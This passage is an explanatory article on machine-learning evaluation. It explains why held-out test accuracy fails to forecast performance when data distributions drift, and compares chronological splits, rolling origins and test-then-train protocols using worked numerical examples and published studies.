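# Why held-out accuracy does not predict performance on changing data, and how test-then-train evaluation works

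## What a held-out test set measures

A held-out test set is a collection of cases with known answers that the builder of a predictive model keeps out of training and uses afterwards to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. This is the usual way to evaluate a machine-learning model, and people usually quote the resulting accuracy to show how good a model is. That accuracy comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only if the new cases come from the same source as the test cases and the source does not change. Many sources do change. Fraudsters adopt new methods, and a shop's customers this year differ somewhat from its customers five years ago. Researchers have developed other protocols for such data, including the chronological split, which trains on past data and tests on later data, and test-then-train evaluation, which uses each new example first to test the current model and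 then to train it.

### Loss and risk

A model is a function that takes an input and returns a predicted label. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of using a student's average homework grade to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. The simplest model predicts a pass if the grade is above a threshold and a fail if it is below. The training data are last year's students, whose grades and exam results are known.

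A loss function assigns a penalty to each kind of error. Most work on classification uses the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Its average over a set of cases is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Some applications need different penalties for different errors. Seldin's example is a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire then costs as much as 1,500 false alarms, so an alarm that never rings is worthless even though it is right almost every day.

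What the builder wants to know is the loss on cases that have not happened yet. Write P for the joint distribution of inputs and labels, meaning the probabilities with which each pair of an input X and a label Y turns up. The risk of a model f is its expected loss on a pair from P:

R(f) = E[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

With the zero-one loss, risk is the probability that the model gets the next case wrong. It can only be estimated from examples, because the distribution P is unknown. Risk depends on both the model and P, so the same pass-mark threshold has a different risk for last year's students than for students in a year when the examiner sets harder questions.

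### The random split

We cannot estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on the training data. Seldin shows why with the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts that a new student will have the same outcome as the past student with the most similar grades. The rule makes no mistakes on the students it has stored, since each student's nearest neighbour is that same student, but it will make many on new students.

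The remedy is to shuffle the examples, set some aside, train on the rest, and then compute the average loss on the ones set aside. Replacing one test example with a fresh example from P doesn't change the model, because the test example wasn't used to build it. Both examples come from the same distribution, so the expected loss is the same too. This holds for every test example, so the expected value of the average is R(f). The estimate is therefore unbiased, which means that its average over all the test sets one might have drawn equals the true risk. Any single score can still be off. For example, a test set of one example gives an unbiased estimate that is always either 0 or 1.

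The builder does not have to collect data twice, because randomly splitting one random sample in two is equivalent to drawing a training set and then an independent test set (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014, *Understanding Machine Learning*).

All of this depends on the i.i.d. assumption, that the examples are independent and identically distributed. Independence and identical distribution play separate roles, as two old collections of handwriting show.

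Independence means that one example carries no information about another beyond what P already implies. Around 1960, in what may have been the first train-test split, Woody Bledsoe used scanned characters from 50 writers, training on 40 of the writers and testing on the other 10. If he had shuffled the individual characters instead, each person's handwriting would have appeared in both the training and test sets, and the score would have overstated how well the system read handwriting from new writers.

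Identical distribution means that every example in training, testing and later use comes from the same P. In the original data behind MNIST, a well-known benchmark of handwritten digits, Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the test digits. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups and split the mixture again. The training and test digits then followed one distribution, so the guarantee applied, but only to digits from that mixture of writers. A random split makes the training and test sets alike, but it doesn't make them resemble the cases the model will meet later.

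### How close the score is to the risk

An unbiased estimate is not much use without a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality provides one. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, let the test set hold m independent examples from P, and fix the model before looking at any of them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average test loss differs from the true risk by no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

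For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm of 40 is about 3.689. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root of that is 0.0136, so with 95% probability the test accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. A model that scores 90% probably has a true accuracy between 88.6% and 91.4%. The margin is 4.3 points with 1,000 test examples and 0.14 points with a million. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of m, making it ten times narrower requires a hundred times as many examples.

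The formula does not depend on the model, how the model was produced, or what P looks like. It is the same for a threshold on a homework grade and for a neural network with billions of parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David contrast this with guarantees based on training error, which are looser because they must include a term for how flexible the family of models is.

The model must not depend on the test examples, a condition that is easy to break in practice. If someone lists k models in advance and scores all of them, the bound still holds with ln(2k/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). For 100 models and 10,000 examples, the margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.0 points, and the larger margin covers all 100 models at once. Problems arise when the scores guide the choice of model. Seldin describes a researcher who dislikes the test score of a nearest-neighbour model, tries a neural network, sees a lower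 test loss and adopts the network. The network's test loss is no longer an unbiased estimate, even if the researcher still calls the data a test set, because the choice depended partly on luck with those particular examples.

The method took over largely because the bound leaves model builders so much freedom. The page for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reduces the method to a single trick: split the data, let builders do anything they like with the training part, and rank the results on the test part. Evaluators don't need to understand how the models work, which suited funders. In the 1980s, when AI research had a reputation for overpromising, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, had speech-recognition groups work on shared data and graded the programme by their scores. In 1987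 David Aha, then a doctoral student, started the UCI repository, which gave researchers shared data sets for comparing algorithms. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how such benchmarks grew from an aid to funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating models, so that researchers now judge a new algorithm largely by whether it beats the best previous score.

### Data streams and drift

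Seldin advises shuffling the examples before the random split, in case they are in an irrelevant order such as alphabetical, unless the order carries information worth keeping, as in a file of product reviews sorted by date.

A data stream is a sequence of examples that arrive in time order, each drawn from the distribution at that moment. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard situation, in which a system has only the examples up to some point in time and must apply its model to later ones. The paper writes P_t for the joint distribution at time t and defines drift between times t and u as P_t ≠ P_u. The i.i.d. assumption is the special case in which P_t is the same P at every t and the examples are independent. Risk also depends on time, so R_t(f) is the expected loss of the model f on an example from P_t.

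A joint distribution factors as P_t(X) · P_t(Y | X) or as P_t(Y) · P_t(X | Y), and the common kinds of drift correspond to changes in these factors.

Drift in the inputs is a change in P_t(X). Webb and colleagues mention a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic data while its mix of customers slowly changes. If customers with the same characteristics still behave as before, only the mix has changed, which many authors call covariate shift.

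Drift in the class frequencies is a change in P_t(Y). For example, at a clinic that predicts from symptoms whether a patient has flu, flu accounts for a much larger share of patients in January than in August, though its symptoms are the same in both months. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls this drift prior probability shift when P(X | Y) stays the same.

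The relation between input and label drifts when P_t(Y | X) changes, so that the same input now has a different correct label. When tax law changes, for example, a taxpayer who files the same return can go from compliant to non-compliant.

These kinds overlap. Webb and colleagues observe that the class frequencies cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y | X) changes too, which invented numbers for the clinic illustrate. Suppose 90% of flu patients have a fever and 10% of the others do. In August, with flu at 5% of patients, 14% of all patients have a fever and about a third of those have flu. In January, with flu at 30%, 34% of patients have a fever and nearly four in five of those have flu. Flu causes fever as often as before, but the inputs have drifted, and the best guess for a feverish patient has changed from no flu to flu. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a change in P(Y | X) changes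 the class frequencies instead. A factory makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate, and then halves the defect rate of one. The mix of products stays the same, but the overall defect rate falls to 7.5%.

Papers on drift use different terms for the same changes. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) calls a change in P(Y | X) real drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift. Webb and colleagues call a change in P(Y | X) class drift, which could be mistaken for a change in class frequencies, and list "prior probability shift" as another name for it. Researchers also disagree about which changes matter most. Webb and colleagues cite one group who hold that changes in P(Y | X) do, because they force an update of the model, and another author who replies that a change in P(X) can make rare and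 badly handled cases common. For evaluation, it is convenient to define drift as any change in P_t, because risk is an expectation over the whole joint distribution and a change in any part of it can change the risk.

Drift can also be sudden, gradual or recurring. A stock-market crash is sudden because prices follow a new pattern almost at once. A recession is gradual, and so is the change in card fraud when a bank's customers receive cards with a new kind of chip, because the new frauds spread only as fast as the cards do. Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution, as the seasons do for weather, or as happens when a phone user treats the same app one way at home and another way at work. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) divides slow change into gradual drift, in which the old and new distributions alternate until the new one prevails, and incremental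 drift, in which the stream passes through mixtures of the two. On Cyber Monday, the one-day online sale after Thanksgiving, a shop's data look very different for a day and then return to normal. Researchers disagree about whether a system should adapt to such a brief change or ignore it.

### A frozen model and a learner

A frozen model, such as a spam filter on a device that never receives an update, stays the same after training. Its quality over time is the curve R_t(f) for a fixed f, which only drift in P_t can change.

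A learner is a procedure that keeps producing new models as labelled data arrive, such as one that refits a mail provider's spam filter every night on the messages users reported that day. If f_{t−1} is the model the learner has built from all data before time t, the curve of interest is R_t(f_{t−1}). This curve depends on drift and on the learner, which improves as it sees more data and recovers from changes at a speed that depends on its design. A crude method that adapts within a day may do better than a precise one that needs a month of data, even if the precise one would win on a static test set.

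Hoeffding's bound, as stated above, applies to one model fixed before the test. Haug and colleagues argue that a single static split is therefore unsuitable for a model that keeps learning, because it captures only one stage of training, and a stream with no natural end has no obvious stage to pick. They also show that there is little agreement on what to do instead. They collected published accuracies for the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive and uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide when it has seen enough to add a branch. On the Covertype data set, five papers reported 66.83%, 68.30%, 73.71%, 80.31% and 80.34% for nominally the same algorithm. The spread of 13.51 points is about ten times the sampling margin of a 10,000-example test set, and Haug and colleagues attribute it to differing evaluation strategies and unspecified behaviour.

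## Why the held-out score does not carry over to later data

A held-out test estimates R_0(f), the risk of a model f on the data distribution at the time the test set was drawn. People who deploy the model want to know R_t(f), its risk at a later time t. The two are equal if the distribution never changes.

### Sampling error and change in risk

Let R̂_0(f) be the average loss of f on m test examples from P_0. Adding and subtracting R_0(f) splits the gap between the score and the later risk into two parts:

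R̂_0(f) − R_t(f) = [ R̂_0(f) − R_0(f) ] + [ R_0(f) − R_t(f) ]

The first bracket is sampling error, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds and which shrinks as m grows. The second bracket is the change in the model's risk since the sample was drawn. It does not depend on m, so collecting more examples from P_0 does not change it.

If f makes 10% errors on a large test set from P_0, we can conclude that it will make about 10% errors at time t only if R_t(f) is close to R_0(f). The test set provides no evidence that the two are close, because all of its examples come from P_0.

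A held-out score can still match later performance when the data drift, since the changes may cancel out or fall on inputs that the model handles equally well before and after. The model's error can also fall. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, scored two versions of the language model GPT-5.6 on test questions grouped by year. Both versions did worse at predicting scientific citations for newer papers but better at answering questions about newer news articles. In both cases, a score from an old year was a poor guide to a recent one. They also ran 19 open models on 12 dated data sets and used each year's score to predict a later year's. The prediction errors grew steadily as the gap widened from one year to eight.

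### A moving threshold

An artificial example shows how large the second bracket can become. Inputs X are uniform between 0 and 1. The correct label is 1 if X lies above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Noise flips 10% of the labels at random, so no model can exceed 90% accuracy. The threshold starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.001 at every step.

Someone fits a model perfectly at step 0, with its own threshold at 0.5, and never changes it. Suppose the true threshold has since moved a distance d. On the inputs between the two thresholds, a share d of the total, the frozen model predicts 1 where the correct label is now 0, so it errs 90% of the time. On all other inputs it errs only when noise flips the label, which is 10% of the time. Its risk is therefore

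0.9 d + 0.1 (1 − d) = 0.1 + 0.8 d

At step 100 the true threshold is 0.6, d is 0.1, and the error is 18%. At step 200 the error is 26%. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 82% and then to 74%, although neither the model nor the input distribution has changed.

Suppose the step-0 test set had 10,000 examples and the model scored exactly 90% on it. The 95% interval runs from 88.6% to 91.4%, and the model's accuracy falls below it after step 17. With a million test examples, the interval is ten times narrower, and the accuracy falls below it at step 2. The larger test set gives a better estimate of R_0(f), but its interval fails sooner as a forecast of later accuracy.

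A larger test set also barely reduces the root-mean-square error. When the step-0 score is used to forecast accuracy at step 100, this error is 8.006 points with 10,000 test examples and 8.000 points with infinitely many.

### When the ranking reverses

Often the builder only wants to know which of two candidates is better, such as the frozen model and a learner that keeps updating on new labels. If the learner trails the true threshold by 0.01 because those labels always describe the recent past, its error at every step is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 10.8%, and its accuracy is 89.2%.

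At step 0 the frozen model is better by 0.8 points. The two models disagree only on inputs between 0.49 and 0.50. About 100 examples in a test set of 10,000 fall in that range, and the frozen model gets about 90 of them right. The difference is about eight times its standard error, so the frozen model would score higher on practically every test set of this size. At step 10 the learner's threshold reaches 0.50 and the two models are identical. After that the learner is better, by 7.2 points at step 100 and 15.2 at step 200.

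Scoring the updated models on the old test set makes the problem worse. The last column of the table shows the accuracy the learner's current model would get on data from step 0.

| Step | True threshold | Frozen model, accuracy now | Learner, accuracy now | Learner's current model on step-0 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 90% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 89.2% | 89.2% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 82% | 89.2% | 82.8% |
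| 200 | 0.70 | 74% | 89.2% | 74.8% |

The frozen model always scores 90% on step-0 data. By step 200, it scores 15.2 points higher than the learner on the old test set but 15.2 points lower on current data. The learner scores lower on the old test set because it has followed the threshold, while the old labels are based on where the threshold used to be.

The ranking of two frozen models can also reverse. A model with its threshold at 0.6 would score 82% at step 0, lower than the model with its threshold at 0.5, but at step 100 it would score 90%, which is higher. Inferring that f will beat g later because f beat g on the test set therefore assumes that the difference R_t(f) − R_t(g) keeps its sign.

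Real data show milder versions of this. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* follows 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. A decision tree and a simpler linear rule were fitted to every second customer among the first 5,000 to predict who would turn out to be a bad customer. They then classified other customers in order of arrival. The tree had a lower cost of errors at first, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used the tree much before then, because it had to wait two years to see how the first loans ended. The paper attributes the tree's decline to the way more elaborate models capture small features of the distribution, which are less likely to persist than coarse ones. It also quotes the credit-scoring specialist Bruce Hoadley, who said that a test sample is supposed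 to represent the future population, but "it is usually a random sample of the current population".

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) also found that the neural networks with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training period lost accuracy fastest on later data. The networks were trained on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts, and the ones that did best at first relied on localized, highly distinctive features. Networks that reused general-purpose representations from earlier training on other data had lower accuracy at first, but it declined more gradually. Thomas and colleagues report pairs of language models whose ranking reverses from one period to the next, including different sizes of the same model.

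### Why some assumption about the future is unavoidable

No scoring method can predict a model's performance on later data without some assumption about how the data change, and the proof is short.

In a hypothetical stable world, the distribution is P at every step. In a reversed world, it is P up to step T, and every label is flipped from step T + 1 on. The data up to step T have the same probabilities in both worlds, so an evaluator who sees only those data must make the same forecast in both. A model that is 90% accurate under P is still 90% accurate at step T + 1 in the stable world, but only 10% accurate in the reversed one. A forecast of 90% is therefore off by 80 points in the reversed world. The forecast with the smallest worst-case error is 50%, which is off by 40 points in both worlds and would be the same for any model, whatever its accuracy under P.

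A century of stable data is as compatible with a reversal tomorrow as a week of stable data. This applies equally to a random split, a chronological split and test-then-train evaluation, since all of them compute their scores from past data.

Learning faces the same limit. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, imagine an adversary who at each step picks one of two rules at random, either "every label is 1" or "every label is 0". Past labels then give no information about the next one, and no algorithm can be right more than half the time on average. Scholz and Klinkenberg (2006), in *Boosting Classifiers for Drifting Concepts*, conclude more generally that learning a changing concept is infeasible without some restriction on the kinds of change that can occur.

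The i.i.d. assumption is one such restriction, and a severe one, since it allows no change at all. Anyone who uses a held-out score to predict later performance is therefore assuming that the data distribution will stay the same. The useful question is whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

### Bounded drift

The usual replacement is bounded drift, the assumption that the distribution may change at every step but only by a limited amount. Helmbold and Long introduce it with Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years and woke out of step with the world. They ask how long a sleeper can nap between glimpses of the world and still keep up with it. In their version the inputs always come from the same distribution, a target function h_t gives the correct label at step t without noise, and successive targets must satisfy

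Pr[ h_t(X) ≠ h_{t+1}(X) ] ≤ Δ

In the moving-threshold example, leaving the noise aside, successive targets disagree only on a strip of width 0.001, so Δ is 0.001.

In 1992, Peter Bartlett let the joint distribution of inputs and labels drift but limited the distance between P_t and P_{t+1}. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) measures that distance by total variation, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. In the example, the chance of a label 1 changes by 0.8 on a strip of width 0.001, so the total variation distance per step is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008.

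This version leads directly to a corrected forecast. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, a model's risk cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions, and over t steps the distances add up to at most tΔ. Putting this together with Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_t(f) ≤ R̂_0(f) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ) + tΔ

For the frozen model at step 100, with 10,000 test examples, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.0136 + 0.08 = 0.1936, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 80.6%. The true accuracy is 82%. A million test examples would raise the guarantee to 81.9%, and no number of examples can raise it above 82%. Bounded drift also rules out a sudden reversal. Reversing every label in the example changes the distribution by a total variation distance of 0.8, which takes at least 1,000 steps at 0.0008 per step.

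The assumption also makes it possible to bound how well a learner can do. Helmbold and Long study how fast the target can drift while a learner keeps its probability of a mistake below ε. The answer depends on d, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of possible targets is. Their algorithm works when the drift rate Δ is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)), and they prove that for some common classes no algorithm can work when Δ is more than a constant times ε²/d. When the whole joint distribution can drift, Barve and Long show that the limit for staying within ε of the best function in the class is of order ε³/d, up to a logarithm. Halving the excess error then requires drift roughly eight times slower.

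More data does not remove this limit either. In *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) prove a bound on the risk at the next step that includes the average difference between past distributions and the next one. They stress that one should not expect such a bound to go to zero as the sample grows. Using older examples reduces the sampling error but tends to increase the average difference, so there is a best amount of past data to use.

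The choice of drift measure also matters. If each input in the moving-threshold example also carried a customer number that no model used, and all the customers were replaced overnight, the total variation distance would jump to its maximum of 1 while every model's risk stayed the same. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore use the discrepancy, which is the largest change in expected loss for any model in the class under consideration. Evaluating a single model requires only a narrower assumption. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, illustrate their method with a limit on how much that model's expected loss can change from one period to the next.

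The weak point of the bounded-drift assumption is its limit Δ, which past data cannot establish. The two-worlds argument applies here too, because drift that has been slow so far may still speed up. Scholz and Klinkenberg object that real applications usually cannot guarantee any limit, because someone who reads news online may change interests almost arbitrarily often and radically. A stock-market crash would exceed a small limit in a day.

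Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, relax the assumption by letting the limit on the target's movement differ from step to step, with occasional large jumps. Their learner works without knowing any of the limits, but its guaranteed error rate depends on them, including the limit for the most recent change, which the learner has no labels to measure. Calculating a guaranteed error rate for tomorrow therefore still requires an assumption about how far the target might move by then.

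Another assumption is that change follows a pattern. *Prospective Learning* (2024) models the data as a random process over time. Its learner uses the data so far to choose a predictor for each future step, aiming for low expected loss over those steps. If the distribution is fixed, this expected loss is constant, so a single test score applies to all later times. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) argues that methods that adapt only after a change often fail even when the data evolve in simple, predictable ways.

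The moving threshold is such a case. A learner that had worked out the rate of 0.001 per step could reach 90% at step 200 without seeing another label. But if the threshold stopped at 0.55, the extrapolated threshold of 0.7 would give 78% at step 200, while the frozen model would give 86%. Bounded drift does not specify the direction of change, so assuming it cannot guarantee the 90%, but the assumption still holds when the trend ends.

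### When a held-out set stays valid

The step-0 score is still a valid estimate of R_0(f). No matter how much loan applicants have changed since last year, it estimates how well the model performed on last year's applications, within the usual margin of error.

On a stationary stream, the held-out score also carries over to later data, and the holdout works very well. In *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013) consider learners whose error approaches the lowest possible error, called the Bayes error, as examples accumulate. In the moving-threshold example, the Bayes error is the 10% caused by noise. They prove that the holdout and test-then-train estimates both converge to the Bayes error on a stationary stream. They also note that test-then-train reports somewhat higher errors, which gives the holdout an advantage on such streams. They object to using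 the holdout on streams that change, where the endless supply of examples might seem to make large training and test sets the obvious choice.

Held-out sets also work well for comparing methods on a fixed task. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes an experiment in which researchers built a counterpart to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They made the new collection, ImageNot, from noisy web images and kept it as different from ImageNet as they could apart from its size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracies generally do not carry over from one data set to another.

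This is good evidence that a held-out set can rank ways of building a model. It does not settle the loan case, because each design in the ImageNot experiment was trained and tested on the same kind of images, while the bank trained its model on old customers and used it on new ones. Still, comparisons have an advantage over single scores, because drift that lowers two models' scores by the same number of points does not change the difference between them. Han and colleagues use this to choose between two models by estimating the difference in their losses directly. A wrong choice then increases the loss by no more than the error in that estimate.

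A held-out set can be valid on a drifting stream if, as Lu and colleagues require, it represents exactly the concept in force at the time of the test. In the moving-threshold example, fresh examples drawn at step 100 would correctly show 82% for the frozen model and 89.2% for the learner. Lu and colleagues conclude that this rule is practicable only with artificial data. There, whoever wrote the generator knows when the distribution changes and can draw as many examples from P_100 as needed.

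In a real stream, labelled examples arrive a few at a time while the distribution changes. If the moving-threshold stream delivered one labelled example per step, a test set of the latest 100 would mix examples whose thresholds differ by up to 0.1. Accuracy on that set would overstate the frozen model's current accuracy by about 4 points on average, and with only 100 examples the sampling margin would be 13.6 points.

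## Splitting by time: chronological tests and rolling origins

An evaluator usually starts with dated examples that cover weeks or years, and the score depends on how the evaluator divides them. A random shuffle puts examples from every period into both the training set and the test set. A chronological split trains the model on earlier examples and tests it on later ones, which is the order in which people train and use a model.

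### Why shuffling raises the score

Suppose the file holds the moving-threshold examples from steps 0 to 100, when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.6, with so many examples per step that sampling error is negligible. The best single threshold for the whole file is 0.55. It is 0.025 away from the true threshold on average, so the model is 88% accurate on the file, and a shuffled test set also gives 88%. Over the next hundred steps, the true threshold rises to 0.7 and the model's accuracy falls from 86% to 78%, averaging 82%. The shuffled score therefore overestimates accuracy on those steps by 6 points.

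A shuffled test overstates accuracy on later data because its test moments lie between training moments. For an example from step 50, the model has already learned from steps 49 and 51, so it can interpolate. Once the model is in use, it has no later data and must extrapolate. A decision tree that receives the step number as an input can learn a separate threshold for each step, so on a shuffled test it scores close to the maximum possible accuracy of 90%. After step 100 it keeps using the last threshold it learned, 0.6, and its accuracy over the next hundred steps averages 86%.

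Dated examples are often not independent either, because examples close in time resemble each other. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to locate a walker in an old silver mine from a phone's readings of the magnetic field, which the ore distorts differently from place to place. The phones took 50 readings a second, and the researchers cut the recordings into windows of up to 700 readings (14 seconds). If a new window starts at every reading, consecutive 700-reading windows share 699 readings. If the windows are then split at random, most test windows have a near-copy in the training set.

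Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tried to separate the effect of near-copies from the effect of drift. Their detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It used half-second windows of network traffic and electrical measurements to distinguish five kinds of attack on an electricity grid from normal operation. They scored it with macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's cases that the detector finds with the share of its alarms for that class that are correct.

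They first used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The score was 0.96 when the parts were shuffled. It fell to 0.93 when each part was an unbroken stretch of time, because far fewer test windows had near-copies in the training set. But the model still trained on data from after the test stretch. When they trained only on the past, the score averaged 0.88 over eight split dates, and was 0.80 on a single split that trained on the first 75% of the data and tested on the rest.

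Hoque and colleagues attribute 0.03 of the drop to near-copies and most of the remainder to drift. Some of the eight splits also had less training data than cross-validation did, which alone could lower the score. But the later splits had the most training data and generally scored lower, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main cause. All the scores, including those from the splits by date, are probably too high, because each class came from its own recording and a classifier can learn to recognise the recording instead of the attack.

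They then repeated the shuffled test and the test over eight dates with four other kinds of model:

| Model | Shuffled macro-F1 | Eight split dates, training only on the past |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that also sees the four previous windows | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gradient boosting (trees that correct one another's errors) | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Neural network that sees one window | 0.91 | 0.86 |
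| Logistic regression (a linear rule) | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Shuffling added between 0.05 and 0.12 to each score. When the models trained only on the past, the four best scored within 0.03 of one another, and the model with the highest shuffled score came third. The shuffled scores are therefore a poor guide to which model to choose.

In the mine, shuffling hid the effect of a phone or person absent from the training data. Platte and colleagues trained 112 network configurations under three splits and measured macro precision, which is the share of predictions for a location that are correct, averaged over 95 combinations of place and walking direction. The median was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 when the test data came from a new phone, and 0.532 when they came from a new phone and a new person. Excluding the 16 configurations that never learned the task, the ranking under the random split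 had practically no correlation with the rankings under the other two. Those two splits are by group, like Bledsoe's split by writer. A split by date reveals the same weakness only if phones or staff change during the period the data cover.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, made a similar comparison for models that predict how far something will spread, such as a social media post or a cited paper. On citation data from the American Physical Society, seven models had errors between 38% and 151% higher under a time-ordered split than under a random one. CasFlow, the best model under the random split, went from an error of 1.06 to 2.66. The best model under the time-ordered split was the paper's own, CasTemp, with an error of 1.92.

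Not all of this increase comes from the split. The random protocol counts citations from the date each paper appears, while the time-ordered protocol counts them within fixed five-year windows, so the models were solving somewhat different tasks. On the other three data sets, the best model stayed the same but the ranking of the others changed. Peng and colleagues say that the size of the effect depends on the data set.

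### Which model, on which period

Holzinger and Colletti arrange the possible tests in a grid they call a temporal drift matrix. They divide the timeline into periods and train one model on all the data up to the end of each period. Each row corresponds to a model and each column to a test period. If a model trained on data from the test period, they score it on examples they had set aside from that period. The table below is a temporal drift matrix for the moving threshold, with periods of 50 steps.

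| Training data | Accuracy on period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 89% | 86% | 82% | 78% |
| Periods 1–2 | 88% | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| Periods 1–3 | 86% | 89% | 86% | 82% |
| Periods 1–4 | 84% | 88% | 88% | 84% |

The diagonal, from 89% at the top left to 84% at the bottom right, contains the held-out scores for the latest training period. Scores to its right are for data from after training ended. The protocols differ in which cells they fill.

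A single chronological split fills part of one row. The model trained on periods 1 and 2 scores 84% on period 3 and 80% on period 4, so the frozen model averages 82% over the test period. Using that average as a forecast assumes that the data will change after the end of the file about as much as they changed after the split date, and that the model will stay in use for about as long as the test period lasted.

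Builders normally refit a model on the whole file before they release it, so the released model is not the one they tested. Suppose the file covers periods 1 and 2. In a chronological split, a model trained on period 1 gets 86% on period 2. The released model, refitted on both periods, gets 84% in period 3. The chronological score is therefore 2 points too high, and the shuffled score of 88% is 4 points too high. Builders also have to choose the model's settings using only data from before the split date. If they choose the settings that do best on the test period, the model depends on data that would not have existed at the split date.

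A rolling origin repeats the split at successive dates, refitting the model each time. The origin is the date on which the training data end. Testing each model on the next period fills the cells just to the right of the diagonal (86%, 84% and 82%). Each score belongs to a different model, so together they describe the refitting procedure. They carry over to later use if people refit on the same schedule, get labels as promptly as the test assumed, and the data change as they did in the test periods. The trend matters as well as the average. Here the average is 84%, but the model trained on periods 1 to 4 would get only 80% in period 5.

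The decline comes from the growing training window. It keeps all the old data, so the model falls further and further behind the threshold. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) contrasts this with a sliding window, which drops the oldest block at each step. A model trained only on the latest period would get 86% in the next one every time, because it always trails the threshold by the same distance. On a stable stream, a growing window works better because the model learns from more data. The test should therefore use the same kind of window as the deployed model.

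An evaluator can also leave a gap between the training period and the test period, which Cerqueira and colleagues describe as a way to make the two sets more independent. In the mine recordings, a gap of 700 readings would prevent test windows from sharing readings with training windows. A gap can also represent the delay before labels arrive, such as the two years the British bank waited to see how its loans ended.

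A gap between the training and test periods makes the model older when the test begins, which lowers its score under steady drift. Training on period 1, skipping period 2 and testing on period 3 gives 82% instead of 86%. The lower figure is right for someone whose labels always arrive one period late, but too low for someone who gets them at once. An evaluator who uses a gap therefore assumes that it matches the label delay in actual use, and that it is long enough that examples on either side no longer resemble each other as neighbours do.

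Periodic holdout scores a learner's current model at intervals on a reserved test set. Suppose the evaluator reserves examples from period 2 and never replaces them. The models trained through periods 2, 3 and 4 score 88%, 89% and 88% on this set, so their accuracy looks steady. When each model is tested on the period right after its training ends, the scores are 84%, 82% and 80%. A fixed test set measures current accuracy only if the data distribution has not changed since the evaluator collected the set.

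The evaluator can instead renew the test set from recent data. If the set always consists of examples held out at random from the latest period, the three scores are 88%, 86% and 84%. They show the decline but stay 4 points above the accuracy in the following period, because the test examples again fall between training examples in time. The evaluator can avoid this by collecting the set after the learner's last update, but still has to assume that the distribution hardly changes while the set fills up and until the next renewal. The learner also can't train on the reserved examples until the evaluator retires them.

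*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of time-stamped data sets, defines two evaluation protocols. Eval-Fix uses a single chronological split. It trains one model on all data up to a fixed date, tests it on each later period, and reports the average and worst scores. Eval-Stream updates the model at every period and tests each version on the next K periods. It reports the average of all these scores and the average of each version's worst score. In the grid, Eval-Fix fills the cells to the right of the diagonal in one row, while Eval-Stream fills K cells in every row.

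Yao and colleagues use Eval-Fix as their main protocol because it is simple, but they consider Eval-Stream more realistic for some applications, since many teams update their models often. In Eval-Stream, K is ten years for school portraits and three years for news headlines. An Eval-Stream score applies to a real system if K is about as long as each version of the system stays in use. An Eval-Fix score applies to a model that nobody updates.

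### How much accuracy falls

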